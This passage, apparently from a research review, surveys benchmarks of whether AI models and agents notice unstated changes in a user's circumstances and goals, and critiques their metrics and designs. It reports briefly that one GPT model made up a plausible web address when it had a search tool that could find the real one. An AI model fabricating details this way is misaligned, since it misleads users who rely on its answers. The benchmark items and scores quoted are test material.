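Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. Suppose an earlier message $m_o$ supports a belief $v_o(a)$ about some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they get to work. A later message $m_n$ has to rule that belief out, given common knowledge $\mathcal{K}$:

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

The second condition is that no message after $m_o$, including $m_n$ itself, negates the belief, corrects it or marks it as out of date.

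The formula requires only that the old belief is false. The injured cyclist might now take a bus, take a taxi or work from home, and the test writer doesn't have to decide which. This makes the scenarios much easier to defend than a test of tool calls would be, because a hotel search needs an exact number of guests, and knowing that it's no longer two isn't enough.

In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions a new lease and utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute implies a change in another, as with the leg and the commute. The hotel user's check-out date also depended on her check-in date, but through arithmetic rather than common sense.

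To build a scenario, Chao and colleagues picked one of 104 attributes, and a language model wrote the earlier statement. GPT-5.2 then wrote the later one, which could not refer to anything in the earlier statement or use phrases such as "instead of". After an automatic check, at least one member of the research team reviewed each pair and rejected it if it rested on a loose association or made the change too obvious. Chao and colleagues put each statement in its own short chat and mixed the two chats with 48 others, for about 152,000 tokens in all. They filtered out any other chat that might bear on the change. They also dated the final question to a time when the change still applied, for instance before a leg cast would have come off.

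Some of the cues are strong. One user keeps two nights a week free for friends and later starts a night-shift rotation that leaves one free evening. Others are weak, perhaps because the instructions for spreading changes tell GPT-5.2 to plant clues like a mystery novelist. In one example, a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after the dry heat drove it indoors. Chao and colleagues conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on vacation. They report 95.8% agreement with human judges on the grading of answers, but that figure doesn't measure how many independent readers would infer from the scorpion that the user no longer lives in Portland.

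### Three questions about each change

Each scenario comes with three questions, which the model answers separately. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old belief is still true, such as a request for a new scenic cycling route to the office. The third is an everyday request that mentions neither fact, such as how best to get to the office tomorrow, and a good answer has to take the injury into account. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was also one of the models tested, graded the answers and was given both statements and the link between them.

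The table shows the percentage of questions passed, first for changes within one attribute and then for changes that spread to another attribute. The last two rows show memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Model or system | Recognizes the change | Resists the false premise | Adapts unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
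| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42.0 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 8.0 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
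| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.5 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Changes that spread to other attributes are harder for nearly every model than changes within one attribute, and questions with a false premise are by far the hardest of the three types. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 92% of the changes within one attribute when asked about them, but objected to only 30% of the questions based on the old fact. The other plain models accepted the false premise at least 95% of the time.

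These premise questions refer to "the user" in the third person, as if someone else were asking. If the cyclist instead wrote "since I ride to work every day", the message would be newer than the injury and would be a fair reason to think the leg had healed. An assistant that accepted the premise might well be right, so the near-zero scores probably don't apply to premises that come from the user.

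Models can also recognize a change without acting on it. Qwen3.5-27B recognized 76% of the changes within one attribute but adapted to 39%. GPT-5.4 showed the reverse pattern with changes that spread, recognizing 9% and adapting to 17%, so a model can fail the direct question and still use the new fact when it plans something. Strict grading explains a little of the gap in models like Qwen, since in the human check the judge failed 7 of the 42 unprompted answers that people accepted and passed none that people rejected.

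With a history this long, a model may fail to find the relevant chat. LightMem, which stores extracted memories and retrieves 20 for each question, allows this to be checked separately. For the direct and false-premise questions, the retrieved memories included the new evidence 77.5% of the time. When they did, LightMem still got 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the false-premise questions wrong. The problem starts earlier, when LightMem stores the new fact. The related old memory was among the top three it recalled at that point in 60.5% of cases, but it identified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. A version of each scenario in which the user states the change outright would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from having to infer the change.

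CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' system, decides what has gone out of date as soon as a new chat arrives. It checks facts beyond the one that changed directly, so a user's injury can lead it to reconsider their commute, much as StateForge drops conclusions that rest on a withdrawn requirement. It then marks old facts as stale, or as unknown if it can't tell what has replaced them. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes entirely from questions with false premises. On the other two kinds of question, CUPMem averages 63.8% and Gemini 71.8%.

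### An attitude that reverses over ten turns

In STALE, a single remark conveys the whole change. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced DiMoBench, a test in which the evidence builds up slowly. It has five personas, each with a conversation of 350 turns. The persona's attitude to some topic is stable for 200 turns, then reverses in turns 201 to 210 through three or four events. The user never announces the change. The new attitude shows clearly in the persona's behavior over the next 30 turns, and signs of it are rare after that.

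One persona, Mike, likes karaoke, parties and escape rooms. Around the turning point he begins to decline invitations because of work. One question from this period is whether he is really busy or making an excuse, and the reference answer is that he is busy but wouldn't have declined for that reason before. A later question is whether he still likes lively places, and the answer is no.

Zhong and colleagues can mark that answer as correct because they set Mike's old and new attitudes before GPT-4o wrote the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked every answer against the turns cited as evidence, and people were to review a fifth of the questions. But setting the attitudes in advance doesn't make each clue unambiguous. A man who turns down one party because of work may just be busy, and a careful reader would hardly conclude more at turn 205 but would have far more evidence by turn 240.

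Each persona has 200 questions, for a total of 1,000. Of each 200, 90 are about the period before the change, 10 about the turning point and 100 about the period after it. Because some questions are about the earlier period, a system can't do well by erasing Mike's old tastes. About every 30 turns, the conversation includes decoys, such as small talk or a hypothetical story that uses the same keywords. Several people have similar names, so a system may attribute one person's tastes to another.

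Zhong and colleagues compared five memory systems, all of which were stable before the change. Afterwards, their own system, PreCoMem, recovered fastest and settled at 84% accuracy. EverMemOS, TiMem and O-Mem leveled off at 78% to 80%, while Mem0 never recovered and ended at 54%.

They attribute the difference to how the systems treat weak evidence. PreCoMem keeps a confidence level for each belief and gives every new message a surprise score:

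$$S = \rho\,\big[\lambda\, d_{\text{sem}} + (1-\lambda)\, d_{\text{conf}}\big]$$

Here $d_{\text{sem}}$ measures how much the message differs in meaning from the memories retrieved for it, and $d_{\text{conf}}$ measures how strongly it contradicts them. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The factor $\rho$ is lower when the retrieval scores are spread over many memories, which makes the system more cautious. PreCoMem strengthens its existing beliefs when the score is at most 0.2. Above 0.6, it records a new fact and weakens the beliefs that the message contradicts. Between these thresholds, it stores a tentative hypothesis.

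Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mike declines a party and the message scores 0.6 for distance and 0.4 for contradiction, with $\rho = 0.8$. Then $S = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and PreCoMem records that he may be losing interest in parties. If he said that he now hates them and both measures were 0.9, $S$ would be 0.72 and PreCoMem would immediately lower its confidence in the old belief. An inferred hypothesis starts with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.59 and becomes a fact at 0.80, so it needs support from later messages and fades without it.

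When Zhong and colleagues removed the hypothesis stage, final accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. Without the step that weakens contradicted beliefs, PreCoMem took until about turn 320, instead of turn 250, to get back to 75%. So PreCoMem clearly depends on both steps. But the three closest rivals reach 78% or more without graded confidence, so waiting for more evidence can't be essential to following a gradual change. PreCoMem leads these rivals by four to six points on a test that its own developers designed, and the test's 1,000 questions concern only five reversals.

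Identifying when an attitude changed seems harder than identifying the current attitude. On the 200 questions about one persona, PreCoMem scored 86.2% on the current attitude and 78.3% on the change point.

### A new request that clashes with an old one

STALE and DiMoBench partly test memory because their histories are long. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, September 2026) uses conversations that average three turns. In its main example, a user plans a trip with his wife and kids and wants to avoid crowds, then asks to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He doesn't say the children are no longer coming, but the new plans don't suit them.

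Their benchmark, UC-Bench, contains 300 such conversations in English and Chinese. The model must label the last message as an implicit conflict (127 cases), an explicit revision (86) or normal dialogue (87). The table gives, in percent, the share of implicit conflicts each model labeled correctly and its macro-F1, an average over the three labels that also penalizes false alarms. The last two rows show small models that Wang and colleagues trained for the task on data from an existing method, MultiTurnInstruct, and from their own, SynUC.

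| Model | Implicit conflicts found | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.6 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MultiTurnInstruct | 82.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SynUC | 84.1 | 81.0 |

No untrained model did better than Kimi, and the usual mistake was to label a conflict as normal dialogue. The models had so little text to search that forgetting is unlikely to explain this mistake. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to choose the wrong label when their reasoning missed the conflict the annotators had in mind.

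The models also rarely raised the problem in an ordinary reply. On 60 of the conflicts, the 16 untrained models recognized it in an average of 19.8% of their replies, and the best model in 31.7%. GPT-5.5 recognized it in 30.0% of its replies but labeled only 11.7% of the same cases as implicit conflicts. It may point out that a jazz show is a poor fit for children and still label the request a normal addition.

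That is a defensible reading, since parents do hire babysitters. Wang and colleagues' annotators wrote most of the conflicting messages, and each message needed approval from at least two of three reviewers. For the set based on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, all three reviewers gave the same verdict 88.8% of the time. But the reviewers knew each message's intended label, and agreeing that a message could be a conflict is easier than spotting one unprompted.

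Wang and colleagues also treat implied clashes differently from Chao and colleagues. In STALE, the new fact invalidates the old belief. In UC-Bench, both requirements still hold, and the assistant should ask which one the user wants to keep. The difference makes sense for their main examples, because a broken leg rules out cycling whatever the user prefers, while only the user can say whether the children are coming to the jazz show. The case of the hotel user's sister falls between the two.

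### Grading what the agent does

All of these tests grade answers or labels, so they would not catch an agent that correctly says the user no longer cycles but still passes "bike" to a route planner.

*UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) does grade tool calls. The agent sees a user's past conversations but not the written profile behind them, and has to supply preferences that the current request leaves out, such as a usual hotel budget. It passes only if its calls match one reference sequence, including the arguments that matter. The main benchmark has ten profiles whose preferences stay the same. A preliminary extension, built from ten profiles in the earlier PersonaMem dataset, adds preference updates, and the agent has to follow the latest one that applies.

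| Model | Stable preferences | Updated preferences | Updated, several tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.36 | 48.57 | 26.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.49 | 37.94 | 15.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.98 | 30.08 | 11.79 |

The percentages in both columns are low, and those in the second are only one to five points lower than those in the first. The two sets of tasks aren't matched, so these differences can't measure how much an update lowers scores, but they suggest that most of the failures have little to do with changed preferences. Exact matching also rejects sensible alternatives. On the main benchmark, GPT-5.4's score rises from 31.98% to 67.71% under a looser rule that accepts any valid way of completing the task.

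Yin and colleagues describe the updates as events in the interaction history but don't specify whether the user states the new preference or only implies it. If the user states it, the extension tests long-term revisions. Because this is unclear, the results can't be used alongside STALE's as evidence that agents miss implied changes when they call tools. Yin and colleagues describe the extension as a check that their method can represent updates, and ten profiles are too few to establish much more.

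### Seeing a change that isn't there

An agent can also infer too much. If the hotel user's sister will only join the couple for dinner, an agent that searches for three beds has replaced a correct value with a wrong one. The user never proposed this change, whereas in Intent-Eval the user proposes a change and then rejects it.

STALE doesn't penalize a system for doubting every old fact, because all 400 scenarios contain a real change. For the direct question, the grader even accepts the answer that the old belief may no longer be valid. CUPMem does very well on the two kinds of question where doubt is enough, and much worse where the answer has to use the new fact. An over-suspicious system would produce this pattern, though it could have other causes. Scenarios in which the old fact still holds, such as one where the cyclist chips a tooth instead of breaking a leg, would help show whether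 CUPMem is over-suspicious.

DiMoBench does penalize early reversals, because nearly half of its questions concern the period before the change, when Mike still likes parties and the decoys are already there. The systems' accuracy was stable in that period, which suggests that decoys rarely caused this error. Zhong and colleagues checked PreCoMem for it more directly on another benchmark, AMemGym. A blind audit found that only 5 of PreCoMem's 612 corrections there were unwarranted.

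In UC-Bench, the normal conversations serve the same purpose. The model trained on MultiTurnInstruct data found almost as many conflicts as the one trained on SynUC data, but its accuracy on the other two labels averaged only 62%, compared with 79% for the SynUC model. This difference would not appear in a score based only on conflicts found.

Even so, UC-Bench makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in real use, because 42% of its cases are implicit conflicts. When Wang and colleagues first examined 152 promising conversations from WildChat, they could not reliably identify a single implicit conflict. Suppose one message in 100 contains a conflict, and a detector finds 84% of conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag about 8 real conflicts and 50 harmless messages, so about six out of seven flags would be false alarms.

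In UserToolBench, an agent should fill in a missing detail if it can recover it from the user's history, and ask the user if it can't. It loses credit for guessing and for asking needlessly. GPT-5.4 scored highest on these tasks, at 42.2%, while Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 19.5% despite doing well on tasks with a single tool. Sometimes an agent can look the detail up instead of asking or relying on the user's history. In one case, a user wanted information about an article mentioned earlier but hadn't saved its address. A GPT model made up a plausible address, although it had a search tool that would have found the real one.

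The rule doesn't consider what a mistake would cost, which matters when the history makes a change likely but not certain. If the agent's best guess is wrong with probability $e$, a wrong guess costs $L$ and a question costs the user $q$ in time and annoyance, then asking is worthwhile when

$$eL > q$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the sister doesn't need a bed, and asking the user costs the equivalent of €5. A wrong search wastes perhaps €1 of the user's time, an expected loss of €0.20, so the agent should search for three people and say that it has done so. A non-refundable booking for the wrong number of people might waste €300, an expected loss of €60, so the agent should ask before booking.

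## Changes the user does not announce: Drift-Bench++

The hotel user gives the agent a clue when she mentions her sister, but nothing in the conversation points to her private decision to pay up to €200. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Drift-Bench++ to test hidden changes like this decision. Its simulated user opens with a flawed request, may then change the goal without saying so, and loses patience with questions and mistakes.

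### Goals the user can move to

The tasks come from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent finds and buys a product, and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench. Zhang and colleagues describe each goal $I$ by a frame $f$, which identifies the task, and a set of conditions $C$, such as a product's features and price limit. They then link it to other goals in a graph. A link from goal $i$ to goal $j$ has one of four types:

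| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | $f_i = f_j$, $C_i \subset C_j$ | add faux fur |
| Relaxation | $f_i = f_j$, $C_j \subset C_i$ | drop the size |
| Substitution | same frame and kinds of condition, different values | grey instead of black |
| Pivot | $f_i \neq f_j$ | a different jeans task |

The examples start from a request for black wide-leg jeans in size 3X-Large for under $20. A substitution is a revision, a relaxation is a retraction, and a pivot is a task switch.

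Every goal in the graph is executable, meaning software can run it in the original environment and work out the correct outcome. Zhang and colleagues keep up to eight alternatives per starting goal, and at least one must have a different correct outcome. Some of the others deliberately have the same outcome as the starting goal, because if every change made the old answer wrong, an agent could learn to abandon its answer whenever it noticed a change.

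### A flawed request and a limited budget

The opening request misstates the goal in one of 11 ways, such as leaving out a detail, giving a wrong value or assuming something false. Both this list and the idea of simulated users with different personalities come from *DRIFT-BENCH*, an earlier benchmark of flawed requests. A language model writes the request, and the same model and a second one must independently find the same flaw in it. Software then runs the request as worded. In one version of the jeans task, the user asks for "options that fit my budget" instead of naming $20, and the number of suitable purchases rises from 14 to 25. Zhang and colleagues would have discarded the request if the omission had made no difference.

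The agent can ask about the missing detail, but this uses up patience. If $b_t$ is the patience left and $c(a_t)$ is the cost of the agent's action, then

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c(a_t)$$

The default user starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each question, 4 for each rejected proposal and 1 for each unreadable message. Searches don't use up points because they don't bother the user. An agent can therefore ask five questions, or make two wrong proposals and then a third that counts as final. An agent without enough points left for another question has to submit its best guess.

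### What sets off a change

Other tests also differ in what makes the user change the goal:

| Trigger | Test | When the change comes |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | InterruptBench | 60% of the way through the agent's earlier run |
| Progress | DynaRev | once the agent has reached a set stage |
| Success | AgentChangeBench | mostly after the agent has helped with the last goal |
| Failure | EHR-ChatQA | after an attempt to query medical records fails |
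| Patience | Drift-Bench++ | when the user's patience falls to a threshold |
| A question | Drift-Bench++ | after the agent asks about something that could change |

Scheduled goal changes are easy to repeat, but they can reach two agents at different points in the same task. At step ten, one agent may still be searching while another is comparing results. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues note that successful runs on a website vary widely in length and route, so they wait to introduce a change until the agent reaches a stage that any successful run must pass through. Changes that depend on the agent's success or failure also suit the course of the task, but a strong agent and a weak one may then face different changes.

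In Drift-Bench++, a change has a 60% chance of happening when the simulated user's patience reaches a threshold. A question from the agent can also trigger a change early, with a probability of 10% to 80% depending on the user's simulated personality. Both triggers share a small number of opportunities, so an agent that asks many questions can't cause more changes than the maximum.

An agent that asks relevant questions can still face more changes on average. The default user has one opportunity and a 20% chance of reconsidering after a relevant question. If the agent's first question is relevant, the probability of a change is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$, compared with 0.60 for an agent that never asks.

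The default user's threshold is also 100% of the starting budget, so the change is due before the user has lost any patience. Under the published rules, it comes just after the user answers the agent's first question or just before the user judges the first proposal. In one printed airline episode, it comes before anyone has spoken. The main results therefore provide little evidence about people who change their minds out of impatience. In many episodes, the change works more like a second flaw in the opening request.

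### Buying hair extensions

One printed WebShop episode runs as follows. The last column gives the patience left after each step.

| Step | What happens | What the user now wants | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user asks for 22-inch natural-hair extensions and mentions a budget but no amount | natural hair, 22 inches, pack of 8, under $120 | 10 |
| Search | The agent opens a product, selects the size and reads about its features | the same | 10 |
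| Question | The agent asks about color and budget, and the user says natural black and $120 | the same | 8 |
| Silent change | The user adds a requirement | also quality materials | 8 |
| First purchase | The agent presses "Buy Now" on the wrong page, and the user complains that no product is visible | the same | 4 |
| Silent change | The user drops two requirements | 22 inches, pack of 8, under $120 | 4 |
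| Final action | The agent goes back to the product page and buys, and the user accepts | the same | 4 |

After the agent asked about color and price, the user started wanting quality materials. This can happen because the question influences only the type of change, and the software then picks a goal of that type at random. The agent could not have known about the new requirement. The rejection happened because the agent pressed the button on the wrong page, not because of the new requirement.

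By the end, the user wants less than at the start, so a product that met the original request still meets the final one. The agent succeeded without noticing either change.

The default user has only one opportunity to change the goal, but this episode contains two changes. If the shortened transcript leaves out an earlier question, the episode fits the rules for the "dependent" user, who starts with 12 points and may change the goal at about 8 points and again at about 4.

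### Preferences that appear when the agent shows something

*ACCORD* (August 2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, more naturally links what the agent does to what the user comes to want. Someone looking for running shoes may not know that some have carbon-fiber plates. When the agent mentions a pair that does, she realizes she wants that feature. *ACCORD* calls this a triggered preference. The simulated user reveals it only if the agent mentions the specific feature, so a general question such as "Any other preferences?" won't elicit it.

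*ACCORD* also includes details the user hasn't mentioned, preferences the user would partly give up, and preferences that no product can meet. In the last case, the user accepts a fallback, such as vanilla protein powder instead of strawberry, once the agent explains the problem. Here the user revises a preference that couldn't be met, whereas a triggered preference adds to the earlier ones without making any of them out of date.

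With a standard prompt, five models from 2025 or earlier scored between 0.71 and 0.80 out of 1 on unmentioned shopping details, but only 0.09 to 0.23 on triggered preferences. The 100 shopping scenarios contain about 35 triggered preferences, so the best score amounts to about eight of them. In the travel tasks, where the agent chooses from about 14 options per booking instead of over a million products, scores on triggered preferences ranged from 0.38 to 0.66. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest type for every model in both domains, but in travel, three of the five models scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences.

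Part of the difficulty comes from the simulated user, which revealed the preference in only 78% of shopping checks and 75% of travel checks when the agent mentioned the right feature. The agents also said little, which gave the user few chances to discover anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, sent an average of about two messages per shopping task. Adding an instruction to decide at every step whether to ask or act made no consistent difference.

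### Measuring success after a silent change

Zhang and colleagues separate several results that a single success rate would combine. Let $H$ be the requirements in the final goal that the agent still had to discover, and $E$ the part of $H$ that the agent received through replies, rejections or tool results. Let $S$ be the score for the final action, which is 0 or 1 in τ²-bench but can be between 0 and 1 in WebShop. A relevant change is one that alters the correct outcome.

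- **Success** is the average of $S$.
- **Earned success** is the average of $S \cdot \mathbf{1}[H \subseteq E]$, which counts a score only if the agent had learned every hidden requirement.
- **Inferred success** is the average of $S \cdot \mathbf{1}[H \nsubseteq E]$, the part that the agent achieved without learning them all.
- **Recovery** is the share of episodes in which the agent learned everything in $H$, whether or not it then succeeded.
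- **Staleness** is the share of failures after a relevant change in which the final action would have been right for the previous goal.
- **Reaction** is the average number of turns from the last relevant change to an accepted proposal, among successful episodes.
- **Post-shift success** is the average of $S$ over episodes with at least one relevant change.

The averages for earned success, inferred success and recovery cover only episodes in which $H$ isn't empty. In the hair-extension episode, the price limit was probably the only hidden requirement left at the end, and the agent had asked for it. If so, the purchase would count as earned even though the agent didn't know about the two changes.

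### Results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that can't ask questions with seven published methods of asking and three agents of their own. Just Ask asks whenever the model is unsure. Belief Graph keeps a map of uncertain details and asks about the most important one. Memory+Verification keeps a list of requirements and checks each proposal against it, and the Self-Evolving Playbook adds lessons from earlier episodes. All figures are for the default user with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged over three runs. Scores are in percent and reaction is in turns.

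| Method | Success | Earned / inferred | Recovery | Staleness | Reaction | Post-shift success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebShop** | | | | | | |
| No questions | 52.54 | – | – | 9.69 | 4.23 | 45.93 |
| Just Ask | 54.80 | 19.23 / 31.38 | 33.93 | 8.43 | 8.62 | 48.82 |
| Belief Graph | 45.60 | 5.33 / 35.51 | 14.21 | 4.43 | 4.75 | 40.82 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 57.98 | 28.85 / 25.97 | 47.91 | 8.05 | 10.09 | 53.25 |
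| **Retail** | | | | | | |
| No questions | 49.85 | 27.64 / 16.00 | 36.85 | 65.60 | 3.01 | 33.25 |
| Just Ask | 67.57 | 31.26 / 32.20 | 42.18 | 72.00 | 4.88 | 56.11 |
| Memory+Verification | 71.59 | 31.46 / – | 40.51 | – | – | 61.93 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 71.41 | 36.50 / 30.94 | 49.66 | 73.92 | 5.57 | 60.52 |

In retail, post-shift success rose from 33.25% without questions to 61.93% with the best method. Just Ask accounted for 23 of those 29 points, so being able to ask mattered more than how skillfully the agent asked. The gains were smaller in WebShop. On airline tasks, post-shift success rose from 28.67% to 40.84% with Just Ask. No other method beat that, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the methods.

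Belief Graph had the lowest staleness in WebShop (4.43%) but also the lowest success (45.60%). Low staleness alone doesn't show that an agent kept up with the user's goal, since an agent that buys things at random would have it too. Belief Graph learned all the hidden requirements in only 14% of episodes, so in most of its failed episodes the result presumably fit neither the new goal nor the old one.

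Staleness can also rise while tracking improves, because it is the share of failures that match the old goal. In retail it rose from 65.60% without questions to 73.92% with the Playbook, because failures that matched the old goal fell by a smaller proportion than failures overall. Without questions, about 67 of every 100 episodes with a relevant change failed, and about 44 of those failures matched the old goal. With the Playbook, about 39 failed, and about 29 of those matched it. These counts assume that the software checked every failure against the old goal.

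A slow reaction isn't necessarily bad either. Agents that ask questions take extra turns, and the measure leaves out episodes in which the agent never caught up.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the Playbook's results mainly to recovering hidden requirements instead of guessing. Its earned success was the highest in all three domains. But in retail, its gain over the agent that couldn't ask was 9 points of earned success and 15 points of inferred success. Apparently, a partial answer was often enough for the agent to work out the rest.

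The retail grader requires the agent to complete the reference actions for the current goal, but it doesn't require the database to match the reference exactly, because the agent may be unable to undo some earlier actions. An agent that exchanged the wrong item and then the right one could therefore pass, even though the customer still has an exchange she didn't want.

### With the changes turned off

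In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues ran the same flawed requests with the same users and patience budgets, but without goal changes. The table shows success without the changes, then with them.

| Method | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61.63 / 52.54 | 73.39 / 49.85 | 56.89 / 46.64 |
| Just Ask | 62.52 / 54.80 | 86.85 / 67.57 | 62.50 / 55.30 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 62.69 / 57.98 | 86.37 / 71.41 | 63.14 / 59.49 |

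This is good evidence that the changes themselves lower success, because the opening flaws are the same whether changes are turned on or off. The averages understate the effect, since the goal stayed the same in many episodes with changes turned on. In retail, the Playbook scored 86.37% with changes turned off and 60.52% in episodes with a relevant change, a gap of 26 points. The gap was 31 points for Just Ask and 40 for the agent that couldn't ask.

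When the goal did not change, Just Ask and the Playbook scored almost the same in every domain. The Playbook's extra record-keeping seems to help only when the goal changes, although its lead in retail is not much larger than the variation between runs. These scores also combine all types of change. Pivots make up about a fifth of the threshold-triggered changes when every type is available, and task switches hurt performance the most in several of Tack and colleagues' experiments.

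### Flawed requests in real use

To find out whether such problems occur outside simulations, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from a commercial agent platform. Each session had at least two user messages. Two language models independently judged whether a later message repaired, revised or changed the original request, and the main analysis kept only cases on which they strictly agreed.

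On this basis, 23.7% of sessions showed some misalignment between what the user had asked for and what the user wanted. This figure includes forgotten details, mistaken assumptions and ambiguous wording in the first message as well as changed goals, so it does not measure how often users change their goals. It is unclear from the paper whether the percentage refers to all 16,596 sessions or only those on which the judges agreed. The analysis also leaves out sessions in which the user wrote only once, so the rate for all use of the platform could be different.

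The misaligned sessions included all four types of goal change. They also needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than matched sessions without misalignment, though misalignment may not have caused the whole difference.

The judges could find a change only if the user eventually gave some sign of it. A customer who silently changed her mind, received the wrong thing and left would look the same as a satisfied one. So the data support the idea that users often have to correct or extend their requests, but can't show how often users change a goal without saying so.

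### Who is at fault when nobody said anything?

An agent can hardly be blamed for missing something the user never said. Drift-Bench++ gives this objection plenty of support. The user's wish for quality materials never appeared in the conversation, and the default user can answer a question truthfully and then immediately change the goal. *ACCORD* goes further, because a shopper who never sees the carbon-fiber plates never forms the preference that the agent fails to meet.

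The simulated user can also mislead the agent. In the airline episode printed in the paper, the agent asks whether to upgrade a booking or cancel it, and the user chooses the upgrade and says not to cancel. The agent follows these instructions and charges $1,072 for the upgrade. The grader rejects the result because the reference actions also include a cancellation. Zhang and colleagues explain that airline policy requires both steps.

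The best reply is that a good agent confirms before a consequential action. *DRIFT-BENCH* reports that agents sometimes take risky actions when they should ask for clarification, so this demand isn't trivial. In a printed retail episode, the agent repeats the details of an exchange before submitting it. The user says this is the wrong exchange and names another order. The agent repeats the new details, and the user corrects it again. The agent has the right item before it changes anything in the database, which takes four questions and eight points of patience. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent's own questions also trigger both changes, but without the later questions it would have exchanged the wrong items.

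A question uses 2 points of patience and a rejected proposal uses 4, so if only patience matters, asking is worthwhile only when the proposal has more than a 50% chance of being rejected. That seems reasonable in WebShop, where the shopper can refuse a purchase. In retail, a wrong exchange can prevent a later return, yet a rejection still uses only 4 points.

A fairer test would grade whether the agent checked when it had reason to. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulation of nine everyday apps. In some of its 516 tasks, an action has become unexpectedly expensive. For example, the user may have told the agent to get approval before buying if the price has gone up. The agent has to ask for approval as well as complete the task, and the user may respond by choosing a different product. Across all the tasks, which also cover ambiguous and impossible requests,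 Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 48.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 41.8%. GPT-5.5 reached 78.1% when it had the user's private information in advance, so much of the difficulty lay in getting that information from the user.

Confirmation covers only what the user wants at that moment. If the hotel user approves a €150 limit and privately raises it a minute later, an agent that searches at €150 has done nothing wrong. An agent that makes a non-refundable booking without ever repeating the details to her is at fault, even if the details happen to be right. Post-shift success counts the first case as a failure and the second as a success. Drift-Bench++ already records when each change happens and what the user has said, so it could separately count wrong actions that the agent took without checking.

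## What the scores can and cannot establish

An agent that fails after a user changes her mind may have failed for another reason, since agents also make wrong tool calls when nothing has changed. Even a wrong call that contains the old value doesn't prove that the change caused the failure.

### Would the agent have failed anyway?

Suppose a test has 100 hotel bookings, each in two versions of the same length. In the changed version, the user asks for a room for two and later says three people are coming. In the control, she says three from the start. The correct final call is the same in both. The agent can write `guests=2` in the control too, perhaps because many hotel tools default to two guests.

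In an example with invented numbers, the agent books correctly in 80 of the controls and 66 of the changed conversations. In 20 tasks, the agent solved the control but failed after the change, and in six it failed the control but succeeded after the change. In 12 of the 20 new failures, the final call has two guests, which is the old value. This does not establish that the old value caused 60% of the new failures.

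To check this, we need to know how often the agent writes "two" when the user changes nothing. The first control run can't provide that figure because we selected only tasks the agent solved in that run, so none of its calls on these tasks could have had the wrong number of guests. A second control run avoids this problem. The table covers the 80 tasks the agent solved in the first run.

| Result | Changed conversation | Second control run |
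|---|---|---|
| New failures | 20 | 9 |
| – with two guests in the final call | 12 | 4 |
| – with only other errors | 8 | 5 |

Nine tasks fail the second time even though the conversation is the same, and four of those calls have two guests. The change therefore accounts for about 11 of the 20 new failures, and about eight of those 11 involve the old value. Supporting a causal claim requires comparing the 12 old-value failures that occur with the change to the four that occur without it, not to all 20 new failures. Chen and colleagues' old-value check on Intent-Eval lacks this comparison.

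Even the eight additional cases might contain other mistakes. To check, testers could replace the 2 with a 3 in each failed call and grade it again. Any call that still fails contains another error, such as a wrong date. A version of the test with a rejected proposal, as in Intent-Eval, would show whether merely mentioning "two" causes as many failures as a real change.

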